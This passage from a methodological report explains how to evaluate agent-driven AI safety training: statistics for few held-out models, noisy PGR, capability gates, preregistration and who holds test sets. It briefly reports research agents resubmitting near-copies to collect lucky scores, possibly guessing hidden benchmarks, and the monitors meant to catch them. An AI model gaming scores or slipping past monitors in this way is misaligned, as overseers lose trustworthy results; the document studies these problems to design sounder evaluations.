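Testing the winner and the middle method on new items from the development benchmarks would help separate these explanations. If the winner's lead disappeared, luck or adaptation had produced it. If the lead remained but the audit grades stayed the same, a ceiling or a floor would be more likely. Auditing a larger model with the same two methods could then distinguish between those two, because a more capable model might have room to become safer.

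Another experiment in the same study gives a further reason not to trust small differences in rank. The researchers repeated the searches for sycophancy and power seeking with a judge that rejected unsurprising ideas. For sycophancy, the best method found under this rule closed 34% of the development headroom, compared with 23% in the ordinary search, but its audit grade was worse and barely better than the untrained model's. For power seeking, both searches reached 41%, but the method found with the novelty rule was far safer in the audits. The development score therefore did not predict which method would do better in the audits. With only one search per condition, the novelty rule may not have caused these differences.

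A positive development score does not guarantee an improvement. The lowest-ranked deception method in the table improved slightly on every development benchmark, but its audit grade was significantly worse than the untrained model's.

This affects how long a search should run. Averaged over the ten faults, the best development score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. If the middle of the leaderboard is about as safe as the top, much of the remaining time improved the score without making the model noticeably safer. An evaluator could test this by auditing the best method at several points during a search, as long as the agents never see the grades.

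### Experiments that used the audit as the score

In their experiment closest to production, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model improve a stronger one, the reverse of the usual setup. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It had to address all ten faults together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it recognize more often that it was being tested.

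The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Petri was the final test in the main experiments, but here the agent received its scores from Petri, which made it the development metric. The 65% is therefore comparable to the main study's development scores of 26% to 96%, not to the results on hidden benchmarks.

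The comparison with the released model is uneven. The 65% is the highest of more than 50 scores, so it is probably a little too high, while the 72% comes from one finished model. The agent also worked only on the faults in this audit, whereas Anthropic's own training has to cover many behaviors that the audit does not measure. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that figure covers only the metric the agent was optimizing.

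Petri generates new conversations each time, so a model can't memorize the test, but it can still adapt to the instructions that define the scenarios, to the auditor's style or to what the judge rewards. The held-out test could have been the public benchmarks from the main study, modified to be hard enough for a stronger model, or a different auditing tool with a different judge.

The same limitation applies to two week-long searches that Chen and colleagues ran on larger open models. They used Petri as the score because one audit of 548 conversations covered all ten dimensions of safety, whereas public benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 separate evaluations for every trained model. The average grade fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on a 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on a 72-billion-parameter one. These results show that agents can improve an audit score on much larger models,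 but not that methods found on small models transfer to large ones, because the agents searched on each large model directly.

### Replication and later training

The April and August studies come from the same company and share two authors, so a replication by another group would be especially valuable. Both teams published their code, and the search systems are cheap enough for other groups to run. The weak-to-strong search cost about $18,000.

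The held-out scores from the Arcadia Impact alignment team's own runs do not measure transfer, because the agents saw them during the search. The agents also submitted near-copies of earlier submissions to collect lucky scores. The team is studying these runs to learn how failures depend on the task, the metric and human input. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the team says it plans to release its system and asks other groups for their logs.

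Transfer over time is also untested. Chen and colleagues measured their models soon after the safety training and did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers often keep training a model to add new abilities, so a method could pass every hidden benchmark and still have little effect on the released model. An evaluator could test this by giving the treated and untreated models the same later training, then repeating the hidden benchmarks and audits on both.

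## What a few held-out models or tasks can show

Chen and colleagues tested each of their ten selected methods on one larger model, and Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4. A test like this can use thousands of prompts and still include only one new model. Every new prompt adds evidence about whether that particular trained model has become safer. Showing that the method will make other models safer requires evidence from other models, because a thousand answers from the same model amount to little more than one result.

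*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines the unit of analysis as the level at which researchers draw conclusions. The unit of observation is smaller, usually a single response. Treating one model's responses as if they came from many independent participants is an error called pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that these responses share the same parameters and training history, so counting them as independent inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

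The same reasoning applies to tasks. Wen and colleagues' results on math and code count as two results about new tasks, no matter how many problems each test contained. Chen and colleagues studied ten faults, so their sample size is ten for the claim that agents can fix well-known faults in general.

### Why more prompts don't replace more models

Suppose an evaluator applies a method to *m* held-out models and measures the gain on *n* prompts for each. The true gain varies between models with standard deviation τ, and the result on a single prompt varies around its model's true gain with standard deviation σ. The variance of the average gain is then

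$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mn}.$$

Adding prompts reduces only the second term. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) derives the same two variance components for multilingual benchmarks, with languages in place of models.

The table assumes a τ of 10 percentage points and a σ of 50. That σ is about right if training changes the outcome on a quarter of the prompts.

| Held-out models | Prompts per model | Results in total | Standard error of the average gain, in points |
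|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 2.4 |

Using ten times as many prompts with five models hardly reduces the error, but spreading the original 1,000 results over 20 models cuts it by more than 40%. The formula assumes that each model answers its own sample of prompts. If all the models answer the same prompts, the formula has a third term for prompts on which the method helps or harms every model, and only more prompts can reduce that term.

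Running the same benchmark again on the same model helps even less. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) breaks down the variance in repeated evaluations of reasoning systems and finds that differences between whole runs account for about 1% of it. Item difficulty accounts for much more, as does variation in how well particular systems do on particular benchmarks and items. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging within one study design reduces the noise from items, prompt wording and repeated runs, but not the effect of which model was chosen.

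### Five model pairs or twenty

For weak-to-strong methods, the unit is a teacher-student pair. Suppose an evaluator measures a method's PGR on several independent pairs and finds a standard deviation of 0.15 between them. The 95% interval for the average is

$$\pm\, t_{m-1}\,\frac{0.15}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t_{m-1}$ comes from Student's *t* distribution. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few pairs.

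| Model pairs | 95% interval for the average PGR | 95% interval for the next pair's PGR | Lowest possible *p* in a two-sided sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±1.35 | ±2.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | ±0.37 | ±0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | ±0.19 | ±0.46 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | ±0.11 | ±0.36 | 0.002 |
| 20 | ±0.07 | ±0.32 | 0.000002 |

A developer who plans to use the method on one new model needs the interval for the next pair. That interval includes the variation between pairs, so with a standard deviation of 0.15 it cannot shrink below about ±0.29.

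The sign test counts how many pairs improved. If the method had no effect, improvements and declines would be equally likely, and five results in the same direction would occur with probability $2\times(1/2)^5=0.0625$. Five pairs therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold, even if the method works on all of them. A *t*-test can reach it with five pairs, since an average gain of 0.30 with the same standard deviation gives a *p* of 0.01. But the test assumes that gains are normally distributed, and five results are too few to check that.

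Wen and colleagues ran their search on a single pair of teacher and student models, which is too few to calculate an interval for other pairs. They chose it partly because the teacher and student differ greatly in ability, so it is also unrepresentative of pairs that are closer in ability. For new tasks, the best method's PGRs of 0.94 and 0.47 average 0.71, with a 95% interval of about ±3.0. The two results are informative about math and code, but they are almost no help in predicting the PGR on a third task.

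Patterns across a few models are just as unreliable. Wang compared two agent-safety benchmarks on seven models and found an apparent trade-off between the scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, roughly what chance alone would produce. Even with all 18 models, the result depended on which developers were included. Leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

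### Noise in PGR

PGR adds a further problem, because it combines the noise in three measured accuracies. If these have the same standard error *e*, and the errors in any two have correlation ρ, the standard error of the PGR is approximately

$$\frac{e}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}\sqrt{(1-\rho)\left(1+P^2+(1-P)^2\right)},$$

where *P* is the PGR. Noise that raises or lowers all three accuracies equally cancels out, so it helps to score all three models on the same items.

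If the PGR is 0.6, the student's gain and the gap each have a standard error of 1.5 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then the standard error of the PGR is 0.07 for a 20-point gap and 0.33 for a 4-point gap. The approximation behind these figures also becomes unreliable for small gaps. A true gap of 4 points can easily be measured as 2, which would double the PGR if the student's measured gain stayed the same.

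One such pair can contribute most of the measurement variance in an average. If four pairs have gaps of 20 points and a fifth has a gap of 4, the fifth contributes 86% of the variance. The standard error of the average is 0.07 with that pair and 0.03 without it. An evaluator can set a minimum gap before the test, but the conclusion then applies only to pairs that meet it. The evaluator can instead divide the total gain over all five pairs by the total gap. This keeps every pair and gives a standard error of about 0.035, but pairs with large gaps count for more.

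The share of safety headroom closed has the same weakness when a model is already nearly safe. With 200 items, sampling error in the trained model's score adds noise of about 0.05 to this share if the score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, but about 0.21 if the score starts at 0.90 and stays there. Chen and colleagues' rule that every baseline must be below 0.9 excludes the worst cases.

### Related prompts and small benchmarks

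Researchers often underestimate the within-model error too, because prompts also come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for a model's tendency to get related questions right or wrong together. The largest difference was on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 and the ordinary one 0.44, so the questions carried only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A safety benchmark that puts the same harmful request into 20 templates has the same structure. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by counting underlying scenarios, not the variants generated from them, towards their minimum of 25 independently scored samples per benchmark.

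Twenty-five samples are still very few. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. If a model resists all 25 attacks in a test, the standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no results, runs from 87% to 100%.

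Clustered standard errors were also too small when there was little data. Of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues tried on clustered questions, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster was reliable at every sample size. This matters for held-out models because an evaluator who treats each model as a cluster may have only five clusters.

Software can now do much of this work. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents another, which chooses a method based on the type and amount of data and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Bowyer and colleagues warn against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, when there are fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo's simulations support this warning. The simulations also show that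 one Bayesian method for paired yes-or-no results becomes less accurate above about 125 items.

### What the capability gate can miss

A small test can also miss real harm, as the capability gate in Chen and colleagues' study shows. The gate uses 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and 200 prompts from IFEval. A method fails only if the trained and untrained models' 95% intervals don't overlap. For scores near 70% on 200 prompts, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so a method can lose up to 12.7 points and still pass. This is consistent with the reported limit of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

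That limit applies to the measured drop, so a method with a true drop of 12.7 points will pass about half the time. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The table compares the gate with other rules, assuming accuracies near 70% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on the same prompts.

| Rule for rejecting a method | Prompts | Measured drop needed, in points | True drop that it catches 80% of the time, in points |
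|---|---|---|---|
| The two separate intervals do not overlap | 200 | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| An interval for the difference, ignoring the pairing, excludes zero | 200 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| A paired interval for the difference excludes zero | 200 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| A paired interval for the difference excludes zero | 800 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

Comparing separate intervals wastes information, because the errors in two scores rarely reach their extremes in opposite directions at once. Arawjo therefore recommends an interval for the difference between the scores. Pairing helps further because many of the same prompts are easy or hard for both models. In this example, a paired interval requires no new prompts and halves the measured drop needed for a rejection.

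Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, McNemar's test, which uses only the items where the two models differ. Suppose the untrained model follows 140 of 200 instructions. After training, the model fails 30 of those but follows 10 that it failed before, for a total of 120. The drop is 10 points, and the capability gate would let it pass. McNemar's test gives

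$$\chi^2=\frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10}=10,$$

which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.002.

Chen and colleagues kept the gate small so that it could run in minutes for every submitted method. A lenient rule is reasonable at that stage because a strict one would also reject harmless methods. If each of three tests wrongly flags a harmless method 2.5% of the time, the gate would reject about 7% of harmless methods. It is better to use the small gate during the search and then run a larger, paired test on the few leading methods.

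Miller gives a formula for planning such a test. The smallest difference that a paired comparison on *n* questions can reliably detect is

$$\delta=(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}.$$

The first factor is 2.8 for 80% power and a 5% significance level. $\omega^2$ measures how much the models' true difference varies from question to question, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the randomness in each model's answers to the same question, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. In another example, where the answers have no randomness, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

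Card and colleagues found that many language benchmarks were too small to reliably detect the improvements researchers reported on them. On the smallest, with 147 items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points. When a test has low power, the significant results also tend to overstate the true gain. If a method's true gain is 5 points and the standard error is 3.2, the result will be significant about a third of the time, and the significant results will average 8.5 points.

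### Ten falls out of ten

All ten methods that Chen and colleagues reported lowered the IFEval score, each by no more than the gate allowed. If each method were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, the probability that all ten would move it in the same direction would be $2\times(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.002. The methods did not cause a general decline, since MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight of them and GSM8K scores were flat or higher for seven.

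The ten results are not independent, however, because the researchers drew the 200 IFEval prompts once and used them for every method. If that sample happened to contain many instructions that safety training disrupts, all ten scores would fall together, and a new sample might show a smaller effect.

The ten faults also involve only five models. Qwen3.5-2B was the target for three faults, three other models for two each, and Gemma-2-2B for one. Methods for the same model share a baseline score, so a baseline that was too high by luck makes all of them look harmful. Suppose training has no effect and *k* methods share a baseline. The baseline and the *k* trained scores are then *k* + 1 measurements of the same ability, and the baseline is the highest with probability 1/(*k* + 1). For the five models together, the probability that every trained score falls below its baseline is

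$$\frac14\times\frac13\times\frac13\times\frac13\times\frac12=\frac1{216}.$$

Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a *p* of about 0.009 instead of 0.002. In the extreme case that methods for the same model always rise or fall together, there are only five independent results and *p* is 0.0625.

The size of the drops is stronger evidence against chance than their direction alone. Five methods lost between 9.5 and 12 points, so the average loss over all ten was at least 4.75. Each method's paired standard error was 3.2 points, so the average would have a standard error of about 1 point if the errors were independent. Even if dependence doubled that, an average loss of 4.75 would still be significant. The most reasonable conclusion is that these methods usually reduce instruction-following ability somewhat, although the gate could not establish this for any one of them. Their true losses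 may also be slightly larger than the measured ones, because methods with lucky capability scores are more likely to pass the gate.

### Showing that the harm is small

A method that passes the gate may still cause harm that the evaluator failed to detect. The gate is easier to pass with a smaller test, because fewer prompts make the intervals wider. With 50 prompts instead of 200, a method could lose about 25 points and still pass.

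Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the models differ by enough to matter until the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a range of differences too small to matter, such as 3 points in either direction, and declares the models equivalent only if the interval for the difference lies wholly inside that range. For a capability gate, only losses matter, so the evaluator can use a non-inferiority test, which sets a limit in that direction only.

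With 200 prompts and a paired standard error of 3.2 points, a method with no measured loss could still have a true loss of up to 5.3 points, at 95% one-sided confidence. A method with a measured loss of 10 points could have a true loss of up to 15. The evaluator needs about 520 prompts to have 80% power to show that a harmless method loses less than 5 points, and about 1,440 to show that it loses less than 3.

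*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether emotional narratives sway models' decisions, and treats differences within 3 percentage points as negligible. It also reports the smallest difference it could reliably detect, which was about 44 points with 20 responses per condition and 2.2 points with all 14,618 responses. Finding no effect with only 20 responses per condition would therefore mean little. The observed difference across all responses was 0.3 points. The calculation counts individual responses, so it supports a claim about the models tested but not about models in general.

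Wang found no significant association between any of three safety benchmarks and success at ordinary tasks after adjusting for general knowledge. But with 19 models, the analysis could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. For one benchmark, the interval ran from −0.79 to +0.23. Wang therefore does not conclude that the benchmarks measure something separate from task ability.

### Getting more from few models

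Pairing, which means testing both methods on the same models or prompts, is usually the easiest way to make a comparison more precise. Suppose an evaluator compares two weak-to-strong methods, each with a standard deviation of 0.15 in PGR between model pairs. If each method is tested on its own five pairs, the 95% interval for the difference in mean PGR is ±0.22. If both are tested on the same five pairs and their results have a correlation of 0.8, the interval is ±0.12. Pairing removes only the variation that affects both methods, so it cannot show whether the five pairs are representative of others.

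More models with fewer prompts each address that problem directly, but every new model requires another training run. If adding a model costs $c_m$ and adding a prompt costs $c_p$, the most efficient number of prompts per model is

$$n=\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c_m}{c_p}}.$$

With the values of σ and τ used earlier, 30 minutes of training per model and one second per prompt, this gives about 210 prompts per model. Ten hours of computing would then cover about 18 models, or nine if each answered 2,000 prompts. New models add less information if they are closely related to the ones already tested.

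Hierarchical models make better use of results from several models or datasets by estimating them together and shrinking the noisiest estimates the most. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses this approach to compare two classifiers across many datasets. The method gives the probability that one classifier is better and the probability that the two are practically equivalent. Its estimates are more accurate than separate averages for each dataset.

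*DEPART* (2026) applies a similar statistical model to seven language models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It leaves out effects specific to one combination of model, benchmark and language because each combination has only one observation, so those effects couldn't be distinguished from noise. Chen and colleagues' study has a similar limitation. Its agents searched for a fix to each fault on only one model, so the results don't show whether a fault is hard to fix or the model is hard to improve.

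A hierarchical model can't make up for a lack of models. If five pairs have a measured standard deviation of 0.15, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.43. The prior assumptions about that variation then strongly influence the result, so the evaluator should report how much the conclusion changes under different assumptions.

Equivalence margins are the right choice for claiming that a method does no harm, but they require more data than a test for harm. Suppose the loss of capability varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points. With five models, the evaluator could conclude that the average loss is below 5 points only if the measured average loss were almost zero or negative. With enough prompts, such a study can usually support the claim for the models tested, but not for a wider group.

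An evaluator who can't get more models can make a narrower claim. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends treating comparisons among a few models as descriptions of those models, and generalizing to new items from a defined population rather than to other models. Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that their selected methods reduced each of ten faults on two models, drawn from nine open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The results may not be typical even of other models that size, because for each fault they picked the suitable model with the most room for improvement.

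## Fixing the final test in advance and using it once

Calculations of sample size and significance assume that the evaluator has already decided what to measure and what counts as success. If the evaluator makes those decisions after seeing the scores, even a large test set can mislead. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example from research on social media reposts. Using the same data, researchers could predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a message would get at least 10 reposts, but could explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. The first task is easy because few messages get that many. A researcher who tried both could publish only the more impressive figure.

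Preregistration makes such choices visible. Researchers write down their plan and have a third party time-stamp it before they collect or open the data.

### What to fix, and when

Hofman and colleagues propose registering a prediction study in two steps. Before training, researchers record the outcome they want to predict, the source of the test data, any filtering, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. After training but before testing, they record the final model, its settings and random seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and every change from the first plan. They then use the test set "once and only once".

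The same two steps work for a search by automated researchers. The evaluator can fix most of the rules before the search, when nobody knows which choice would favor the winner. Only the code and weights have to be fixed after the search ends.

| Decision | Example of a rule | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of attacks resisted, averaged over two unseen attack families | Reporting only the family that improved more |
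| Threshold for success | A significant gain over an established method, with a capability loss below 5 points | Counting any gain as a success |
| Exclusions | Retry an unreadable answer once, then count it as a failure | Dropping answers that lower the score |
| Number of finalists | The best three on the selection set | Adding a fourth if the first three disappoint |
| Retuning on a new model or task | Up to five learning rates, compared on separate data | Choosing settings by their final test score |
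| Code and weights | A recorded hash of every file | Late changes to the method or the scoring |
| After a failure | Publish the result and move the test set to development | Quiet retests |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. If the final test involves a new model, the evaluator freezes the code, retrains the method under the retuning rule, and freezes the new weights before scoring them.

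Exclusion rules also protect honest researchers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the researchers had decided in advance that each run must be a single uninterrupted session. When a network outage cut off two runs, they could repeat both without anyone suspecting that they had discarded bad results. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) also used exclusion rules in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They retried an invalid answer once, dropped it if it failed again, and discarded a model's results if more than half its answers were invalid. For a safety test, counting invalid answers as failures is more cautious, because a damaged model might produce nonsense on the hardest attacks.

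Researchers can find it hard to commit to a plan. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their form to predict depression from survey answers, and several needed reminders to choose one option instead of listing possibilities. A fixed plan can also hold researchers to a choice they no longer think is best. One student registered a way of filling in missing answers, came to prefer another, and kept to the plan anyway. Conditional rules reduce this problem. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, suggests rules such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. A safety evaluator could similarly prepare a harder set of attacks in case the untrained model already resists nearly all of the first set.

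Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make selective reporting worse, because researchers can try many versions and report one. Some researchers had objected that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. In a simulation of 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, which tests whether an initial number pulls later estimates toward it, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

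### A protocol with three finalists

Suppose agents have scored 150 training methods against jailbreaks, and the evaluator wants to know whether any of them beats an established safety-training method. The final test has 1,000 unused attack prompts.

1. The evaluator ends the search and saves the complete log, including failed methods.
2. The evaluator scores the ten leading methods on a selection set and keeps the best three, called A, B and C in order of rank.
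3. The evaluator records hashes of the three methods' code and weights and of the scoring program, then registers the completed plan.
4. A custodian, the person or group that holds the test set, scores the three finalists and the established method once, on the same prompts, and releases all the results together.
5. The evaluator applies the registered rules and publishes the results for all three finalists, including any that failed.

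If the models resist about 70% of the attacks and their results on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of each gain is 1.45 points. The results might look like this, with all three finalists passing the capability check:

| Finalist | Gain over the established method, in points | One-sided *p* | Limit under Holm's correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 0.0008 | 0.0167 | Success |
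| B | 3.0 | 0.019 | 0.025 | Success |
| C | 2.2 | 0.064 | 0.05 | Failure |

Without a correction, three methods with no real advantage would produce at least one false success about 14% of the time if their results were independent. Holm's correction limits this to 5%. It compares the smallest *p* with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares all three with 0.05/3, so B would fail. An evaluator who chose the correction after seeing the results could decide whether B succeeded, so the plan has to name one.

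Another valid approach is to test the finalists in the order they ranked on the selection set, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The outcome here would be the same. But if C had ranked first, its failure would have ended the testing with no successes, so this approach depends on a reliable selection set.

Testing more finalists is useful if the selection set may have ranked them wrongly, but it raises the measured gain needed to pass from 2.4 points for a single finalist to 3.1 for the best of three. A's gain of 4.6 points is also slightly inflated because it was the highest of three results. An interval that allows for this runs from 1.1 to 8.1 points.

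### Why one look uses up the test set

Suppose instead that all three finalists fail, mostly on role-play attacks. The agents add role-play examples to the training data, and the revised method does better on the same 1,000 prompts. Those prompts shaped the revision, so the new score doesn't count as a final test result. The old set is now development material, and the revised method needs a new final test set.

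The same applies if the agents learn only that a method failed, because every retry is another chance to pass by luck. Five revisions with no real advantage, each tested at the 5% level, would produce at least one false success about 23% of the time if their results were independent. An evaluator can plan for several tests if the set is large enough and the number of tests is fixed in advance, but a limit of one test is the easiest to check. The set also shouldn't be reused after a success, because later methods will build on the successful one.

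People who understand test sets still find this rule hard to follow. When Hofman and colleagues asked the six students what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described steps that would reuse the test data, such as changing the model's settings and testing again. Two thought they should be able to keep updating their registration. An agent instructed to maximize a score has even less reason to stop, so the custodian should make it technically impossible to use the test data again.

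Reusing a test set can be sensible if the researchers disclose it. After its registered comparison, *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* tried two ways of combining the agents' programs and scored both on the test recordings. One combination did worse than the best single program, and the other improved on it by only 0.0003. The paper kept the single program for its app and stated that the test results had informed this choice, which leaves the registered comparison valid.

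A used test set is still valuable for development, because it gives later searches one more benchmark to optimize.

### The August 2026 study against this standard

Before training, Chen and colleagues' agents wrote descriptions that covered the reasons for each method, at least five related papers, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. In one example, the agent planned to train a model to stick to a correct answer when a user disputed it, and predicted that the model would also do this on questions it had not seen.

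One monitor looked for forbidden data, and a second compared the code with the description and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. The evaluator scored only the exact version of the code that had been approved. When the results arrived, the system published the original description unchanged, so an agent could not invent a new rationale to fit them.

This procedure also answers a common objection to preregistration, that researchers can explore widely and then register only what worked. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many versions they tried, but readers have to rely on their honesty. An automated search can log the versions it tries, and Chen and colleagues have frozen descriptions of 1,601 methods.

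*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register each hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before running a simulation or an automated laboratory test. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that research agents typically confirm that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely that the comparison was fair.

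Freezing each method does not limit how many methods the agents try, so the winner's score is still too high. It also does not fix in advance what the researchers do after the search. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to audit and which to try on larger models, so they rightly treat Petri, which had no role in that choice, as the test.

The audits also fall short of the protocol above because Chen and colleagues report results for three conversation lengths without naming one as the main measure, and compare each method with the untrained model instead of setting a minimum gain. Nearly all of the 60 comparisons (ten faults, three lengths and two model sizes) favored the trained model, so a convenient choice of length can't explain the overall result. The choice could still matter for a claim about a single fault, especially one with a small improvement.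 The researchers could have met the stricter standard without extra computing by registering one conversation length, a minimum improvement and the selection rule before the first audit.

The hidden benchmarks were also publicly available, so agents might have guessed which ones the researchers would use. The agents knew that a hidden benchmark existed, but not its name. Before each search, four other agents surveyed the literature on the fault, including its best-known datasets and benchmarks. An agent working on jailbreaks could reasonably guess StrongREJECT and write training examples in a similar style. The monitor would reject code that used the benchmark's data, but examples that only resemble the benchmark are harder to detect.

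An evaluator can avoid this by writing new test material after the search ends. It takes less work to prepare several possible tests and choose one at random afterwards. The evaluator can publish a hash of the random seed in advance, combined with some secret text so that nobody can guess the seed by trial and error. When the evaluator reveals the seed and the secret text, anyone can confirm that the choice was fixed from the start. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on a year of experiments they cannot undo, committed to the seeds for its test sites this way.

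### What preregistration has achieved in psychology

The strongest evidence comes from registered reports. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews a study's plan before researchers collect any data and, if it accepts the plan, guarantees publication whatever the results. They can add exploratory analyses later but can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval. More than 300 journals now offer this format.

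*An Excess of Positive Results* compares 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

Registering a plan without the guarantee of publication seems to do less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The average share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies more often based their sample size on a calculation of statistical power (55% compared with 23%) and had larger samples (a median of 216 compared with 116). Careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, so even these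 differences may not be effects of preregistration.

The two comparisons counted results differently, and van den Akker and colleagues looked at many results per paper instead of only the first. But their explanation for the contrast is plausible. Both formats discourage researchers from changing the analysis to get a better result, while only registered reports stop journals from rejecting studies because they found nothing. For safety research, this suggests that before a company opens the test set, it should commit to publishing the final test result, because registration alone would not help readers if the company published only its successes.

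Machine learning researchers have tried the full format on a small scale. In 2020 and 2021, workshops at NeurIPS, a major conference, reviewed and accepted papers before the experiments were run. Hofman and colleagues consider this harder to organize than simple registration because every plan needs qualified reviewers.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and about equally novel and creative, which is some evidence against critics' worry that fixed plans discourage unexpected discoveries. Fixed plans should interfere with discovery even less in automated safety research, because the agents can explore freely throughout the search. The rules apply only to the final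 test, and an evaluator who notices something unexpected there can report it as exploratory and test it on new material.

### Who should hold the test set

The separate user account in Chen and colleagues' study protected the hidden data from the agents but not from the researchers, who held the data and could have looked at a result and then tried another method. Some of the students in Hofman and colleagues' study raised the same concern about preregistration in general, pointing out that outsiders often can't check whether a researcher followed the plan, particularly when the data are private.

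A team that keeps its own test set can make its conduct easier to check. The *SlowLab* evaluation would not start unless the hashes of 167 files matched the locked versions. The researchers locked the analysis code before any formal score existed, and they repeated evaluations on a second server with identical results. However, the lock did not include the preregistration documents. The researchers recorded the hashes of those documents only afterwards, although they had uploaded that version of the files before the run.

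Such locks show that the files stayed the same, but they can't show that nobody ran the test privately beforehand. An outside custodian gives better protection if it doesn't benefit from a good result and publishes a log of every time it opens the set. However, companies may not want to hand over the weights of an unreleased model, and the custodian may not want to hand over the prompts. As a compromise, the custodian can run the test on the company's computers under supervision and treat the prompts as used from then on.

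### Replacing a used test set

The easiest way to replace a test set is to prepare several at the start. An evaluator with 5,000 suitable prompts can divide them at random into five sealed sets of 1,000, which will be about equally difficult, and use each set for one final test. The smaller sets make each test less precise. In the example with three finalists, the standard error would be 0.65 points with all 5,000 prompts and 1.45 points with one set. Writing new prompts later avoids this loss of precision, but they may be easier or harder than the originals, so the evaluator should score the established method on them too.

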